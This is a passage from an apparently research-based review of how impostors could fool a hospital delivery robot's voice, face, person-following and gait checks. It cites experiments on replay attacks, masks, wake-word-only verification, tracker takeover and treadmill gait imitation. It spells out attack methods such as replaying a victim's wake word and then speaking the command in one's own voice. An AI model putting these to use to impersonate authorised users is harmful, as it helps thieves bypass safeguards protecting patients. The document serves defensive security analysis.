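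Suppose, using invented numbers, that the visitor's loudspeaker weakens the highest frequencies by 6 decibels, and she holds it right beside the microphone so that no more is lost on the way. Reyes speaks from across the corridor, and the distance and soft furnishings weaken the same frequencies by 6 decibels. A detector relying on that loss could not tell the two sounds apart, so it would have to accept both or reject both.

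Distance also removes some of the evidence that could expose a forged voice. A person speaking close to a microphone produces small bursts of breath, called pop noise, which a loudspeaker does not. Gong and colleagues point out that this effect quickly disappears as the person moves away. Background sound can then cover any faint traces.

Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of noise and playback separately in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*. They played genuine and synthetic speech in six languages through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, then tested detectors of synthetic speech on the new recordings. The equal error rate of the best detector they trained rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. The share of synthetic files it identified from each of four speech programs fell from 82–100% before playback to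 41–66% after.

The researchers then added artificial noise to the original files at signal-to-noise ratios between 15 and 40 decibels. The detector's accuracy on the synthetic speech changed by no more than about three percentage points. So playback hides forgeries in a way that mild noise does not, probably by altering the fine detail that the detector had learned to look for. Poorer recordings also tended to fool the detector more often, so a cheap loudspeaker would not necessarily hinder an impersonator.

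When Müller and colleagues trained the detector on the echo patterns of the same 109 set-ups, its equal error rate on replayed speech fell, but only to about 11%. A hospital could not count on training its detector this way, because it may not know the attacker's equipment and room in advance.

Echo and noise can also cause a detector to mistake a genuine user's voice for a forgery. Some older collections pair clean genuine speech with poor-quality forgeries, so detectors trained on them may learn to treat poor sound quality as a sign of forgery. Müller and colleagues found that such detectors classed almost everything that had passed through a room as fake. In the corridor, a robot using one of these detectors would keep out both the visitor and Reyes.

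### Forgeries that arrive as files

The best-known tests of speech forgery are the ASVspoof competitions, which began in 2015. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes ASVspoof 5 as the latest edition. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 53 teams that took part. The organisers took English audiobook readings by almost 2,000 people, recorded on their own equipment, and added synthetic and converted speech. The final test used 16 kinds of attack, none of which had appeared in training. Some recordings were compressed or passed through a simulated telephone line, but none were played through a loudspeaker.

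On the ASVspoof 5 material, four of the five best systems that were allowed to use outside training data had equal error rates of 3.3–4.3%. The organisers then ran the same four systems on five other collections of genuine and forged speech. The equal error rate was above 10% in 19 of the 20 tests, with a worst result of 26.6%, and was 6.9% in the remaining test. New forgery programs explain only part of this increase, since several of the other collections were older than ASVspoof 5. For teams restricted to the competition's training data, the hardest attack to detect came from an old program that joins snippets of recorded speech.

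ASVspoof 5 also had a task closer to the robot's problem, in which a system had to accept the right person and reject both other people and forgeries. The organisers scored it as

cost = 1.58 × share of right users rejected + 0.16 × share of other people accepted + 0.84 × share of forgeries accepted

The best system scored 0.07. If its three error rates had been equal, each would have been about 2.7%. The best system without outside training data scored 0.28, equivalent to about 11% for each error rate. These scores somewhat overstate the systems' accuracy, because the organisers chose each system's threshold after they knew the right answers.

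A hospital must choose the threshold before the visitor arrives, and a threshold chosen in advance can fail badly. The system that best separated genuine from forged speech produced scores on an unexpected scale, so it gave every recording the same answer at the threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand. A simple conversion of the scores corrected most of the problem, but a user who looked only at the equal error rate would have missed it.

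### Forgeries that come out of a loudspeaker

A detector of synthetic speech may offer little protection against a recording of real speech. Müller and colleagues were studying synthetic voices, so they counted real speech as genuine even when they played it through a loudspeaker. Their detector accepted 97.7% of these replays. That is a good result for their purpose, but in the hospital each accepted replay would be a recording of Reyes that got past the detector.

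Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025), in *EchoFake*, counted such replays as attacks. They collected speech from about 13,000 people, cloned some of the voices, and replayed half of the genuine recordings they had set aside for this and half of the clones at distances of 15–50 centimetres. Detectors trained on older collections had an average equal error rate of 48% on the hardest part of the test, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues then trained three detectors on their own recordings. With familiar equipment, the equal error rates were between 0.3% and 4%. With new people, speech programs, loudspeakers and a new room, they were between 12% and 21%:

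| Detector | Genuine speech rejected | Replayed real voice accepted | Synthetic file accepted | Replayed synthetic voice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 21.1% | 34.1% | 5.7% | 23.6% |
| AASIST | 14.9% | 33.1% | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 11.8% | 32.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

Wav2Vec2, the most accurate of the three designs, caught nearly all the synthetic speech but accepted almost as many replays of real voices as the weakest design did. Its equal error rate of 11.9% does not show this weakness because it averages over all three kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of synthesis traces in a replayed real voice.

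At its middle threshold, the invented hospital robot from earlier rejected Reyes 5% of the time and accepted his recorded voice 90% of the time. Suppose the hospital adds the Wav2Vec2 detector, with the figures above, and the two systems make errors independently. The recording would then succeed 29% of the time, but the robot would reject Reyes 16% of the time. With three independent attempts at playing the recording, the visitor would still have a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

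*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that does much better on the same recordings. It is trained to judge separately whether a human or a machine produced the speech and whether the speech came through a loudspeaker. It also uses measurements of the sound's frequency balance, because loudspeakers differ noticeably in how they weaken frequencies above about 4 kilohertz. Its equal error rate in EchoFake's unfamiliar conditions was 3.05%, compared with 8.11% without these measurements.

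The improvement did not carry over well to other recordings. When He and colleagues tested the same detector on the recordings by Müller and colleagues, its F1 score was 38% for replayed real speech and 40% for replayed synthetic speech. The F1 score runs from 0% to 100% and falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. Both scores were low, though higher than those of every other detector they tried.

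He and colleagues also made their own collection of about 185,000 replayed synthetic sentences in Chinese, using nine loudspeakers, eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses. A version of the detector trained partly on this collection recognised 97% of the replayed forgeries when only the speech program was new to it, 83% when only the playback or recording equipment was new, and 74% when both were. New equipment therefore reduced detection more than a new voice cloner did. A robot's detector could be updated for every new cloning program and still fail because the robot's microphones differ from those in the training data.

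### Microphone arrays and other liveness checks

A robot with several microphones may be able to detect a loudspeaker by comparing the sound that reaches each one. A person's head and a loudspeaker radiate sound differently, and an attacker cannot easily control the differences between microphones. Gong and colleagues built the ReMASC collection of recordings to study this. They recorded 50 people giving voice commands to four microphone arrays from distances of 0.5 to 6 metres, then replayed the commands in the same places. Earlier public collections had mostly used one microphone at close range.

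Newer collections are more useful than ReMASC for studying cloned voices, since its synthetic speech dates from 2019. However, Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, describe it as still the only public collection of real replay attacks recorded with several microphones. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) uses simulated rooms to address the shortage of such recordings.

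Detectors have improved on the ReMASC recordings. Gong and colleagues' original detector used one microphone. The best one in Neri and Virtanen's comparison, from *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (2025), learns how to combine the microphones before it makes a decision. The table gives equal error rates, first for detectors trained in all four places and then for detectors that had no training recordings from the place in question:

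| Place | 2019 detector, familiar | 2019 detector, unfamiliar | 2025 detector, familiar | 2025 detector, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor plaza | 13.5% | 19.9% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| Quiet room, varied positions | 17.4% | 39.9% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Lounge with music and television | 21.3% | 34.6% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Moving vehicle | 22.1% | 48.9% | 14.0% | 24.2% |

Even the 2025 detector would give weak protection in an unfamiliar place. At an equal error rate of 15%, it would reject Reyes about one time in seven and accept the same share of replays. Neri and Virtanen's own method, which maps the direction from which sound arrives in each frequency band, did worse, with equal error rates of 27–43% in unfamiliar places. They attribute this to the method's sensitivity to the room's shape and echo.

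Changing the microphones can harm a detector's performance as much as changing the room. In *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, Neri and Virtanen (2025) trained the 2025 detector on one ReMASC array and tested it on another in the same room. It often did no better than guessing. With about ten minutes of recordings from the new array, it matched a detector trained on that array from the start.

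Meng and colleagues report much higher accuracy for ArrayID, their system for smart speakers. It measures how much the sound varies between microphones arranged in a circle, which cancels many effects of the path the microphones share. In a simulation of a six-microphone speaker with a radius of five centimetres, the spread of distances from the talker to the microphones stayed at about 3.4 centimetres, whether the talker stood one metre away or three. With two microphones, the spread varied between 0 and 7 centimetres depending on the talker's direction.

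Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID with 20 people and 14 loudspeakers at distances of 0.6 to 2.4 metres. It correctly distinguished people from loudspeakers 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.3% in a different room and 98.2% when people walked while speaking or carried the loudspeaker. But the training data for the main test included recordings of the same people. When the researchers left the person being tested out of the training data, accuracy fell to 93% on average and to 75% for one person. A new nurse might therefore have to give the robot a few minutes of commands, preferably in a quiet room, before the check became dependable.

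Noise impaired ArrayID more than it did the detector in Müller and colleagues' experiment. ArrayID's accuracy was 98.8% with white noise of 45 decibels at the microphones and 86.3% at 65 decibels, roughly the loudness of conversation. The two experiments are hard to compare because Müller and colleagues kept the speech much louder than the noise and were looking for traces of synthesis. ArrayID's result is more relevant to a corridor with trolleys and alarms.

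Other liveness checks use a second kind of sensor, so background sound doesn't necessarily defeat them. *VoxAnchor* (2026) points a small radar at the speaker's throat. A loudspeaker vibrates at both the low and high frequencies of speech, whereas a throat vibrates mainly at the low frequencies of the vocal cords and damps the rest. The system accepted more than 97% of genuine users, fewer than 5% of replayed recordings and almost no synthetic speech, but the loudspeaker was only 25 centimetres away. MagLive uses a phone's built-in sensor to detect the pattern of a loudspeaker's magnetic field, which weakens quickly with distance. A robot could ask Reyes to step up to a sensor, but neither result shows that it could check him from across a corridor.

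### Checking only the wake word

In *Light Commands* (2020), a study of commands sent to microphones by laser, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues found that smart speakers with voice recognition turned on checked only the wake word, such as "OK Google", against the owner's voice, and accepted the rest of the command in any voice. An attacker therefore needed only one short recording or clone of the owner saying the wake word to give any command the device accepted.

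It is unclear whether this still holds in 2026. A manufacturer can change the rule with a software update, so a finding from 2020 is weak evidence about current products. The voice comparison could also be lax at the time. In 2019, Gong and colleagues cited a report that similar voices could activate Siri.

A robot's designer could easily make the same choice, because a fixed phrase is simpler to recognise than free speech and a short check is quicker. If the robot listened for "Hello, robot" in Reyes's voice and then obeyed whatever came next, the visitor could play those two words from her phone and ask for the medicine in her own voice. Comparing the whole command with the template would prevent this, though the robot would also have to check that one person spoke all of it.

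### From smart speakers to robots

A robot's own fans and motors add noise. Müller and colleagues found that noise made little difference at signal-to-noise ratios of 15–40 decibels, but the robot iCub recorded speech at only 9 decibels, so their result does not extend to it. Fan noise may be fairly steady and come from a fixed place, so a detector could perhaps learn to ignore it. Motor noise is harder to ignore because it changes with the robot's speed and load.

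Wang and colleagues warn that neural noise-removal programs, an obvious remedy for noisy recordings, might leave marks on genuine speech that resemble those of forgery. A robot that removed its motor noise before checking for forgery might then reject Reyes's genuine voice.

Movement adds another difficulty because the path from Reyes to the microphones can change in the middle of a command. ArrayID's test with walking speakers suggests that a detector can still work in these conditions, but the microphones in that test stayed still and had no motors beside them. The ReMASC vehicle is probably the closest these studies come to a moving robot. It combined engine noise, vibration and a cramped, echoing space, and the 2025 detector had its highest error rate there. However, the microphones and the talkers moved together, so the distances between them hardly changed.

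Some of the findings should apply to robots because they depend on how sound travels. A loudspeaker and a room will change a forged voice much as they do when the target is a phone, and pop noise will still fade with distance. Accuracy will probably also drop with unfamiliar microphones, perhaps by more, because robot makers put microphones in heads and bodies of many shapes, while ArrayID's calculation assumes they form a circle. Neri and Virtanen's ten-minute remedy is promising, but they tested it with stationary arrays in one quiet room. A robot maker might need recordings made in several places and with the robot moving at several speeds.

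The percentages are only suggestive. In EchoFake, the attacks came from a loudspeaker 15–50 centimetres from the microphone, which is realistic for a visitor who walks up to the robot. But the genuine speech came from an existing public collection and was not recorded in the test rooms. Reyes's voice would reach the robot from several metres away, with added echo and noise that might lead a detector trained on EchoFake to misclassify it as loudspeaker playback. In the corridor, the detector could therefore reject more than the reported 12% of genuine speech. ReMASC and ArrayID give a fairer comparison because both include people and loudspeakers recorded in the same rooms, at distances from which someone might address a robot.

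## Can a copied face, body or walk deceive a robot?

A copied face or outfit can deceive a robot, and a copied walk sometimes can. Without a liveness check, a face recogniser will usually match a good photograph of Reyes to his template, and a robot that follows people by their clothes may switch to someone dressed the same way. Software now detects most photographs and screens, even on unfamiliar cameras, but it is less reliable at detecting silicone masks when people are walking. Experiments on imitating a walk have produced conflicting results, mainly because researchers measured walking differently and gave the imitators different kinds of help.

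### Photographs, screens and masks

The visitor could print a portrait of Reyes from the hospital's website, but the print is flat, doesn't blink and has the texture of paper. A video of him on a tablet blinks and speaks, but the screen gives off its own light and may show a fine pattern of pixels. A mask shaped like his face has a three-dimensional nose and cheeks and moves with her head. It takes the most work to make, because she needs detailed measurements or photographs of him, and the mask must resemble him closely enough to match his template.

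Many liveness checks ask the person to make a movement. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Practice of System Penetration Testing* (2025) gives blinking and opening the mouth as typical examples. A printed photo fails this test. A recorded video passes only if it shows the right movement at the right time, so the robot should choose the movement at random. The camera also has to see the movement clearly. The iCub robot captured faces about 32 pixels wide, which leaves about six pixels for each eye. Reyes would therefore have to come close, face the camera in good light and do as the robot asks. A moving robot can arrange this if it stops first, but a nurse who is wearing a surgical mask and has full hands may not want to cooperate.

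A depth check asks less of him. The robot measures the distance to many points on the face, and a flat print has no nose. But depth cameras lose precision with distance. For a camera with two lenses, the error is roughly

depth error = distance² × matching error ÷ (focal length × gap between the lenses)

A two-lens camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, lenses 10 centimetres apart, and software that matches points between the two images to within a quarter of a pixel would have a depth error of about 1 millimetre at half a metre. At three metres the error would be about 4.5 centimetres, which is more than a nose sticks out from a face. Two-lens cameras also need enough light to find matching points. Some depth cameras project infrared light and work in the dark, but strong sunlight can swamp that light. A depth check does little against a mask, because a mask has real depth. Surve and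 colleagues note that researchers have found weaknesses in authentication systems based on depth.

A third check uses reflected light. The robot flashes a random sequence of colours from a screen or lamp and looks for the same sequence on the face. An old video cannot contain the right sequence, and a flat surface reflects the light more evenly than a nose and cheeks do. Distance is a serious problem here too, because light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance. A face three metres away receives about a hundredth of the light it would at 30 centimetres, and the corridor lights may hide the colours. Reyes and the robot would both have to keep fairly still, because movement also changes the brightness of his face. A mask would reflect the colours much as skin does, so this check is better at stopping recordings than masks.

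All three checks are easier at the drawer than across a corridor. The robot could take a request from a distance, then stop and examine Reyes at arm's length before opening the drawer. Low cameras make this harder. In *TPT-Bench*, Ye, Zhan and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera 72 centimetres above the ground on a cart, with its sensors at heights typical of mobile robots. If Reyes's face is 1.6 metres up, that camera sees it from about 16 degrees below when he is three metres away and about 40 degrees below when he is one metre away. Moving closer makes his face larger in the image but steepens the viewing angle.

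### Unfamiliar cameras and unfamiliar forgeries

Other detectors search an ordinary image for signs of forgery, such as paper texture or odd reflections. They are attractive for robots because they need no special action from the user. Their main weakness is that they can learn the peculiarities of the cameras and forgeries in their training data.

Researchers usually test for this with four public collections of genuine and forged faces. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes training a detector on three collections and testing it on the fourth. The usual score is the average of the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of forgeries that the detector mistakes for living faces.

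Recent detectors have low error rates. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports an average error of 3.74%, ranging from 2.5% to 5.25% across collections. *CPG-PAD* (2026) reports 2.46% after training on only two collections and testing on the other two. On the same test, a leading method from 2024 had an error of 5.64%, and one from 2020 had 23.89%. If a detector accepted 3.74% of fake faces, the visitor's photograph would get past it about once in 27 attempts.

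A robot maker could lose much of this accuracy by reusing a general-purpose vision network. *DIME* (2026) reports an error of 5.43% on unfamiliar collections for a network trained on faces, compared with 15–17% for most general-purpose networks in the comparison. Both the face images used for training and the training method contributed to the gap.

The four standard collections contain photographs and screens but no masks. Researchers test detectors on a wider range of forgeries by leaving one type out of the training data and then using it in the test. The context-predictive detector had an average error of 3.36% on a collection with 14 types of attack, but its accuracy varied considerably between types. *FMA-Net* (2026) describes a detector that can combine several kinds of camera image and had an average error of 3.17% over nine unfamiliar types of attack. On another collection, it made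 no errors with unfamiliar prints or full-head masks and had an error of 0.37% with flexible masks, but it did less well with replayed images. An attacker can choose the type of forgery that works best, so the average error may make a detector look safer than it is.

### Masks in front of a moving camera

In the recent experiment closest to the robot's situation, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) used camera glasses to film 50 people showing their own faces and 15 people wearing silicone masks (*Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*). In a corridor and outdoors, people walked towards the wearer of the glasses from about six metres away. In parked-car tests, they sat one or two metres from the camera. The mask wearers also wore wigs and hoods, and sometimes spectacles.

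Ramachandra and colleagues set each detector's threshold on one group of people and masks, then tested it on others. Their own detector, which learns to separate signs of a mask from effects such as blur and brightness, gave these results:

| Training scene | Test scene | Mask images accepted | Genuine images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| Walking | Walking in the corridor | 5.15% | 20.59% |
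| Walking | Walking outdoors | 5.16% | 29.98% |
| Car | Walking in the corridor | 20.52% | 2.84% |
| Car | Walking outdoors | 20.52% | 1.09% |
| Walking | Car | 0.04% | 38.37% |

The detector was nearly perfect with seated people in a familiar scene. With walking people, it either rejected many genuine images or accepted many masks, depending on the training scene. Most of the other detectors did worse. One of them, after training in cars, accepted 82.8% of the mask images from the walking tests.

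These percentages are very uncertain because the researchers had only four masks, and each of the three runs tested the detector on one of them. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.16% acceptance rate runs from 0% to 100%. For the 20.52% rate, it runs from about 7% to 46%, which is better evidence that the detector accepts some masks in an unfamiliar scene.

The effect of light is even less clear. For almost every detector, the share of masks accepted was practically identical in the corridor and outdoors. Such close agreement would be unlikely by chance, so the researchers may have divided only the genuine images by lighting. When the detector had been trained on walking people, daylight increased the share of genuine faces it rejected from about 21% to 30%.

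The experiment measured whether detectors noticed a mask, but an impersonator must also pass face recognition. The visitor's mask would have to look like Reyes, so she would be less likely to open the drawer than to pass the mask detector. A 2018 experiment, by contrast, put face anti-spoofing on an actual robot.

### Taking over from the person a robot follows

Suppose Reyes asks the robot to follow him to the ward. Many following robots have no information about who they are following. *Autonomous Person-Specific Following Robot* (2020) explains that the user or experimenter often marks a person in the first image or asks them to wear a certain colour. The robot then tracks that person or that colour.

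Other robots build a template of a person's whole appearance. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes a system that cuts the person out of the background and computes an embedding from each cut-out. The template stores the embeddings' average values and how much they vary, and the robot later accepts anyone whose appearance matches it closely enough. Clothes and build make up most of a full-body image, so two nurses of similar size in the same uniform could be hard to tell apart.

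A robot can also lose the right person when that person changes clothes, as Reyes might by putting on a gown or taking off a jacket. *CARPE-ID* (2023) describes a system that adapts to such changes. In ten trials covering 837 metres, a robot followed five people who changed their appearance and walked among obstacles in a laboratory where others were working. It stayed with the right person every time. The others were bystanders, so the trials provide little evidence about someone who tries to take the person's place.

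A template that adapts over time can absorb an impostor's appearance, as the TERESA robot's face records can. Ye and colleagues describe a method that adds new observations to a running average. Suppose the robot mistakes the visitor for Reyes, and each new image counts for 5% of the average. After 14 updates with her images, they would make up just over half of the template. If Reyes then came back, the robot might treat him as the stranger.

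Most tests of robots that follow people measure accidental switches, in which the robot loses one person and follows another by mistake. To create a harder test of this kind, Ye and colleagues filmed from a cart as nine students led it through canteens, markets, metro stations and other crowded places. In 5.3 hours of recordings, the student being followed disappeared from view 2,177 times, or about once every nine seconds. Each disappearance was a chance for the tracker to choose the wrong person, but none of the passers-by were trying to be mistaken for the student.

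Someone could also deliberately make the robot lose Reyes. In simulations reported in *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a bump that turned the robot away from its target cut the success of every target-following system tested by 81–95%. According to the paper, such failures are easy to trigger deliberately. A visitor could bump the robot and then stand where Reyes had been, but the simulations tested only the effect of the bump.

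*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) compares how often an attacker can make tracking software mistake one person for another with how often the software makes that mistake when nobody is attacking. The comparison used surveillance and driving cameras, and covered both people dressed alike and people dressed differently. The software gives each person a label, predicts where they will be in the next image, and uses these predictions to decide who gets which label. An attacker who walks close to somebody and stops and starts at the right moments can cause a label to move from one person to another. Success depended on the attacker's skill, and a tracker that can handle less regular movement was harder to fool.

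Tests of robots that follow people lack a comparison between how often the robot switches to another person in ordinary crossings and in attempted takeovers. If the rate in ordinary crossings were a hypothetical 10%, a rate of 12% in attempted takeovers would mean the impostor's tactics had added little, while 60% would mean they had added a great deal. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes deliberate attacks on drones that follow people, but the attacker uses an umbrella with a specially computed pattern to draw the drone closer. The umbrella misleads the tracking software without making its holder look like anyone else. No impostor in any of these experiments dressed as the person a robot was following and stepped into that person's place.

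Repeated face checks could catch a takeover, provided they are quick enough. Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, tested them on phones and laptops. They joined recordings of different people to simulate one person taking a device from another. The system kept a trust score, which started at 1, and locked the device when the score fell below 0.5. It updated the score every second:

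new trust = w × old trust + (1 − w) × similarity of the current face, with w = e^(−1/45) ≈ 0.98

The slow updates prevent a brief head turn from locking out the real user. But the system takes 38 seconds to lock when an intruder's face has a similarity of 0.12, and 42 seconds when it sees no face. That delay might be acceptable on a phone, but on the delivery robot, the visitor could empty the drawer before the system reacted. The people playing intruders also didn't try to avoid detection, so a test with photographs or masks could give worse results. When several faces were in view, the system checked only the largest, so the visitor could avoid detection by holding a photograph of Reyes near the camera.

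### Learning someone else's walk

Experiments on imitating gait, the way a person walks, have given conflicting results. Almohamade describes two, both using body-worn motion sensors. In one, hours of training brought little improvement. In the other, a treadmill helped an imitator raise the false acceptance rate from 5.8% to 43.66%.

In *Gait Mimicking*, Mjaaland (2009) enrolled 50 people and obtained an equal error rate of 6.2% with ordinary walking, but trained only seven people to imitate someone else's walk. Six of them had five sessions of about an hour each, according to Kumar, Isik and Phoha (2020) in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)*. They watched videos of their attempts, saw scores for how much their walk differed from the target's, and in one session walked behind the target. The seventh practised for about 60 hours over six weeks.

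To look for learning, Mjaaland fitted a curve to each person's results:

distance from the target's walk on attempt i = β₁ + β₂ × e^(β₃/i)

As the number of attempts grows, e^(β₃/i) approaches 1, so the curve levels off at β₁ + β₂. An imitator can expect to succeed only if that level is below the system's acceptance threshold. Six of the seven imitators seemed to have such a limit. *The Plateau*, a paper on the experiment, reports that most imitators got worse over time. They could copy simple details, but their walk became uneven and mechanical when they changed several things at once. Some looked almost like the target on video while their sensor readings remained far from the target's.

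*Treadmill attack on gait-based authentication systems* (Kumar, Phoha and Jain, 2015) used a different approach, which is explained in the 2020 follow-up. An attacker first obtains motion data from the target's phone, for example through a malicious app. The imitator walks on a treadmill, varying speed, step length, step width and thigh movement, while a computer records how each change affects the sensor readings. The computer then suggests adjustments, such as walking faster, until more than 70% of the imitator's values for each of five measurements fall within the target's range.

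The 43.66% figure comes from one classifier, a random forest. Across all five classifiers in the 2015 study, the average false acceptance rate rose from 5.66% to 38.30%. Almohamade mentions two attackers, but according to the follow-up, a single imitator copied all 18 users.

The results probably differ mainly because the systems compared different things. Mjaaland's system compared the shape of the movement throughout a step, after stretching the recordings in time to line them up. The treadmill systems used summary measurements, such as averages and counts of peaks, from several seconds of walking. Many different walks can have similar summaries, so the imitator did not need to reproduce the target's whole walk. The treadmill also kept the speed steady, and the imitator received computer feedback on what to change, whereas Mjaaland's volunteers struggled to attend to many details at once.

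The 2015 imitator also had the advantage of training on the same measurements that the recogniser used. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reused the recordings but chose a separate set of 30 measurements for each user, and the attack's average success rate against the same five classifiers fell from 38.30% to 22.85%. When they extended the test to six classifiers and 15 combinations of sensors, the imitator's average success rate was 26%, compared with 4% for ordinary impostors. The classifier with the lowest overall error in ordinary tests was the easiest to deceive, accepting 2% of ordinary impostors and 41% of the imitator's attempts.

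Neither experiment shows how many people could learn to do this. Mjaaland's six short-term volunteers all copied the same target, and the person on the treadmill may have been unusually good at it. Later results are mixed. Kumar and colleagues summarise a 2017 study by Muaaz and Mayrhofer in which five people trained in copying body movements tried to imitate four others with live feedback, and none succeeded.

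An attacker may not need to learn a particular person's walk. Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023), in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, recorded nine people walking in 178 different ways and tested every recording against each user's template. Choosing the closest recording raised the average false acceptance rate from 6–14% to 32–40%. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *One Cycle Attack*, used clustering, which groups similar patterns, to attack systems that read a walk from motion sensors, and found they could compromise most existing methods. The 2020 treadmill paper classes that attack as feeding invented data into the software, so it would not help a visitor who can only walk past the robot.

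The treadmill is also a poor tool for attacking the hospital robot. Kumar and colleagues suggest that thieves could steal a locker and open it wherever they keep the treadmill, but the visitor would have to reproduce Reyes's walk on the corridor's ordinary floor. She would also need Reyes's phone data to practise.

### What a camera sees of a walk

A robot is more likely to watch Reyes walk than to read a sensor on his hip. Its camera records his outline as well as his movement, and the outline is much easier for an impostor to copy. The University of Southampton's *Gait biometrics still walking the walk* (2011) announced a televised demonstration in which camera-based gait recognition withstood deliberate spoofing. In 2013, researchers used only clothes to deceive a gait recognition system in a test that used recordings from the university's own camera tunnel.

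Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues (2013) report in *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks* that 22 people walked through the tunnel in white overalls, without imitating anyone's walk. The equal error rate was 28%, compared with 4% for 113 people in an earlier test without the overalls. The increase is large, but the clothes may not explain all of it because the two groups differed.

At a threshold that rejected 10% of genuine attempts, the system accepted about 60% of impostors wearing clothes that matched their victim's, and about 80% when they also targeted the person closest to them in build. Hadid and colleagues then divided each image of the body into ten horizontal strips and compared the strips separately, so that misleading parts of the outline would not affect the rest. This reduced the two rates to about 15% and 20%, but slightly increased errors in ordinary use.

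They mention hospitals as places where an intruder would need a uniform anyway to avoid suspicion. A robot that enrolled Reyes in uniform there would lack much of the information that distinguishes him from his colleagues. A visitor of his height and build who borrowed scrubs might fool the robot more easily than someone who had spent weeks practising his walk.

Computers may also be able to forge the walk itself. In *An Experimental Consideration on Gait Spoofing*, Hirose, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) tried to turn one photograph of a person into a sequence of outlines that imitates their walk. To deceive a robot with this sequence, an attacker would have to show it to the camera convincingly or feed it into the software.

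One possible defence is to ask for an unexpected movement. In *Person Identification from Contextual Motion*, Kviatkovsky, Rivlin and Shimshoni (2026) showed 22 people moving objects on a screen and identified each person by how they reached for the objects. The system chooses each new cue to reveal as much as possible about who is responding, so an impostor could not simply rehearse one movement. The researchers say people's movements are hard to imitate, but this is an assumption that needs testing with trained imitators. The user also has to stop and respond to the cues, as with a blink test.

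A moving robot would also have trouble recognising the authorised user's real walk. *RobustGait* (2025) reports that one camera-based recogniser's accuracy fell from 70.2% on clean video to 51–57% with motion blur and about 26% with an out-of-focus image. Such errors would again tempt a hospital to loosen the threshold.

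## Which experiments have set impersonators against robots?

Few published experiments have set impersonators against a robot's identity check, and none of the known ones tested voice checks. In the most informative one, people earned money by imitating how others steered a simulated robot arm, and the system accepted 12.5–29.2% of their movement samples. Several other tests used spliced or computer-generated data instead of an imitator. One thesis tested face checks intended for a humanoid robot against photographs and videos. No known experiment combined a physical robot, a deliberate impostor and the noise or bad light of a hospital corridor.

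### Paid imitators and a simulated arm

For Almohamade's thesis, 32 volunteers each used a computer mouse to guide a ball through an on-screen maze 15 times, while a simulated industrial arm followed the ball. The system learned each person's habits from the ball's speed and acceleration and from the time each stretch took. It checked short samples rather than whole runs. One version cut the recordings every three seconds, and another cut each run at two fixed points in the maze, giving three samples per run.

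Each user had a separate classifier, trained to tell that person's samples from other people's. The thesis compares random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two groups. Without any impersonation, the equal error rates were between 8.1% and 11.6%.

Sixteen of the volunteers then attacked the other 16. Each attacker had two victims and tried two methods six times on each, making 16 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 384 attacks in total. Attackers earned £5 for every accepted attempt.

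In the first method, called shoulder surfing, attackers watched three videos of the victim solving the maze. They could replay the videos as often as they liked, including after a failed attempt. The second method simulated an attacker who had stolen the victim's movement data. Attackers practised with a program that displayed the victim's path. After a rejected run, the program compared the two people's speed, time and path, showed the classifier's estimate of the probability that the real user had made the run, and recommended changes such as slowing down. Attackers practised until they had fooled the system for one whole run or had made at least 20 tries. They got no feedback during the six real attempts.

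| Classifier | Samples | Equal error rate without imitation | Accepted after videos | Accepted after practice with stolen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Three seconds | 8.1% | 28.6% | 29.2% |
| Random forest | Maze sections | 8.2% | 25.7% | 26.3% |
| Support vector machine | Three seconds | 9.3% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Support vector machine | Maze sections | 11.6% | 19.5% | 14.8% |

Almohamade argues that acceptance rates of 12.5% and 13.3% are not particularly high given how much help the attackers had, and concludes that imitation may be quite difficult. A real thief would need both the victim's data and a way to practise with it, and an onlooker would rarely see three runs in quick succession. The maze was also easy to copy, whereas skilled work might involve tiny movements that an onlooker would not notice.

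The random forest had the lowest equal error rates in ordinary tests, but it accepted up to 29.2% of the imitators' samples, about 3.6 times its equal error rate. Anyone choosing a classifier by its equal error rate would have picked the one that was easiest to fool, as also happened in the treadmill experiments on gait. The comparison with the equal error rate is rough, because the system used a fixed acceptance threshold of 65% probability, which may not be where its two ordinary error rates were equal.

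The stolen data also gave attackers little advantage over the videos. In three of the four rows it raised acceptance by less than one percentage point, and in the fourth, attackers did better with videos. Perhaps people can't make much use of detailed feedback, or perhaps a few short videos already give them most of what they can use. The second possibility would be worse for a robot's owner, since anyone in the room can watch. The random forest's results fit it better, because the acceptance rate after videos was more than three times the equal error rate.

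Research on touchscreens also suggests that watching a user can be enough to impersonate them. Almohamade's review describes an experiment with 256 pairs of attackers and victims in which shoulder surfing succeeded 84% of the time. Most of the successful attackers had watched the victim for less than two minutes.

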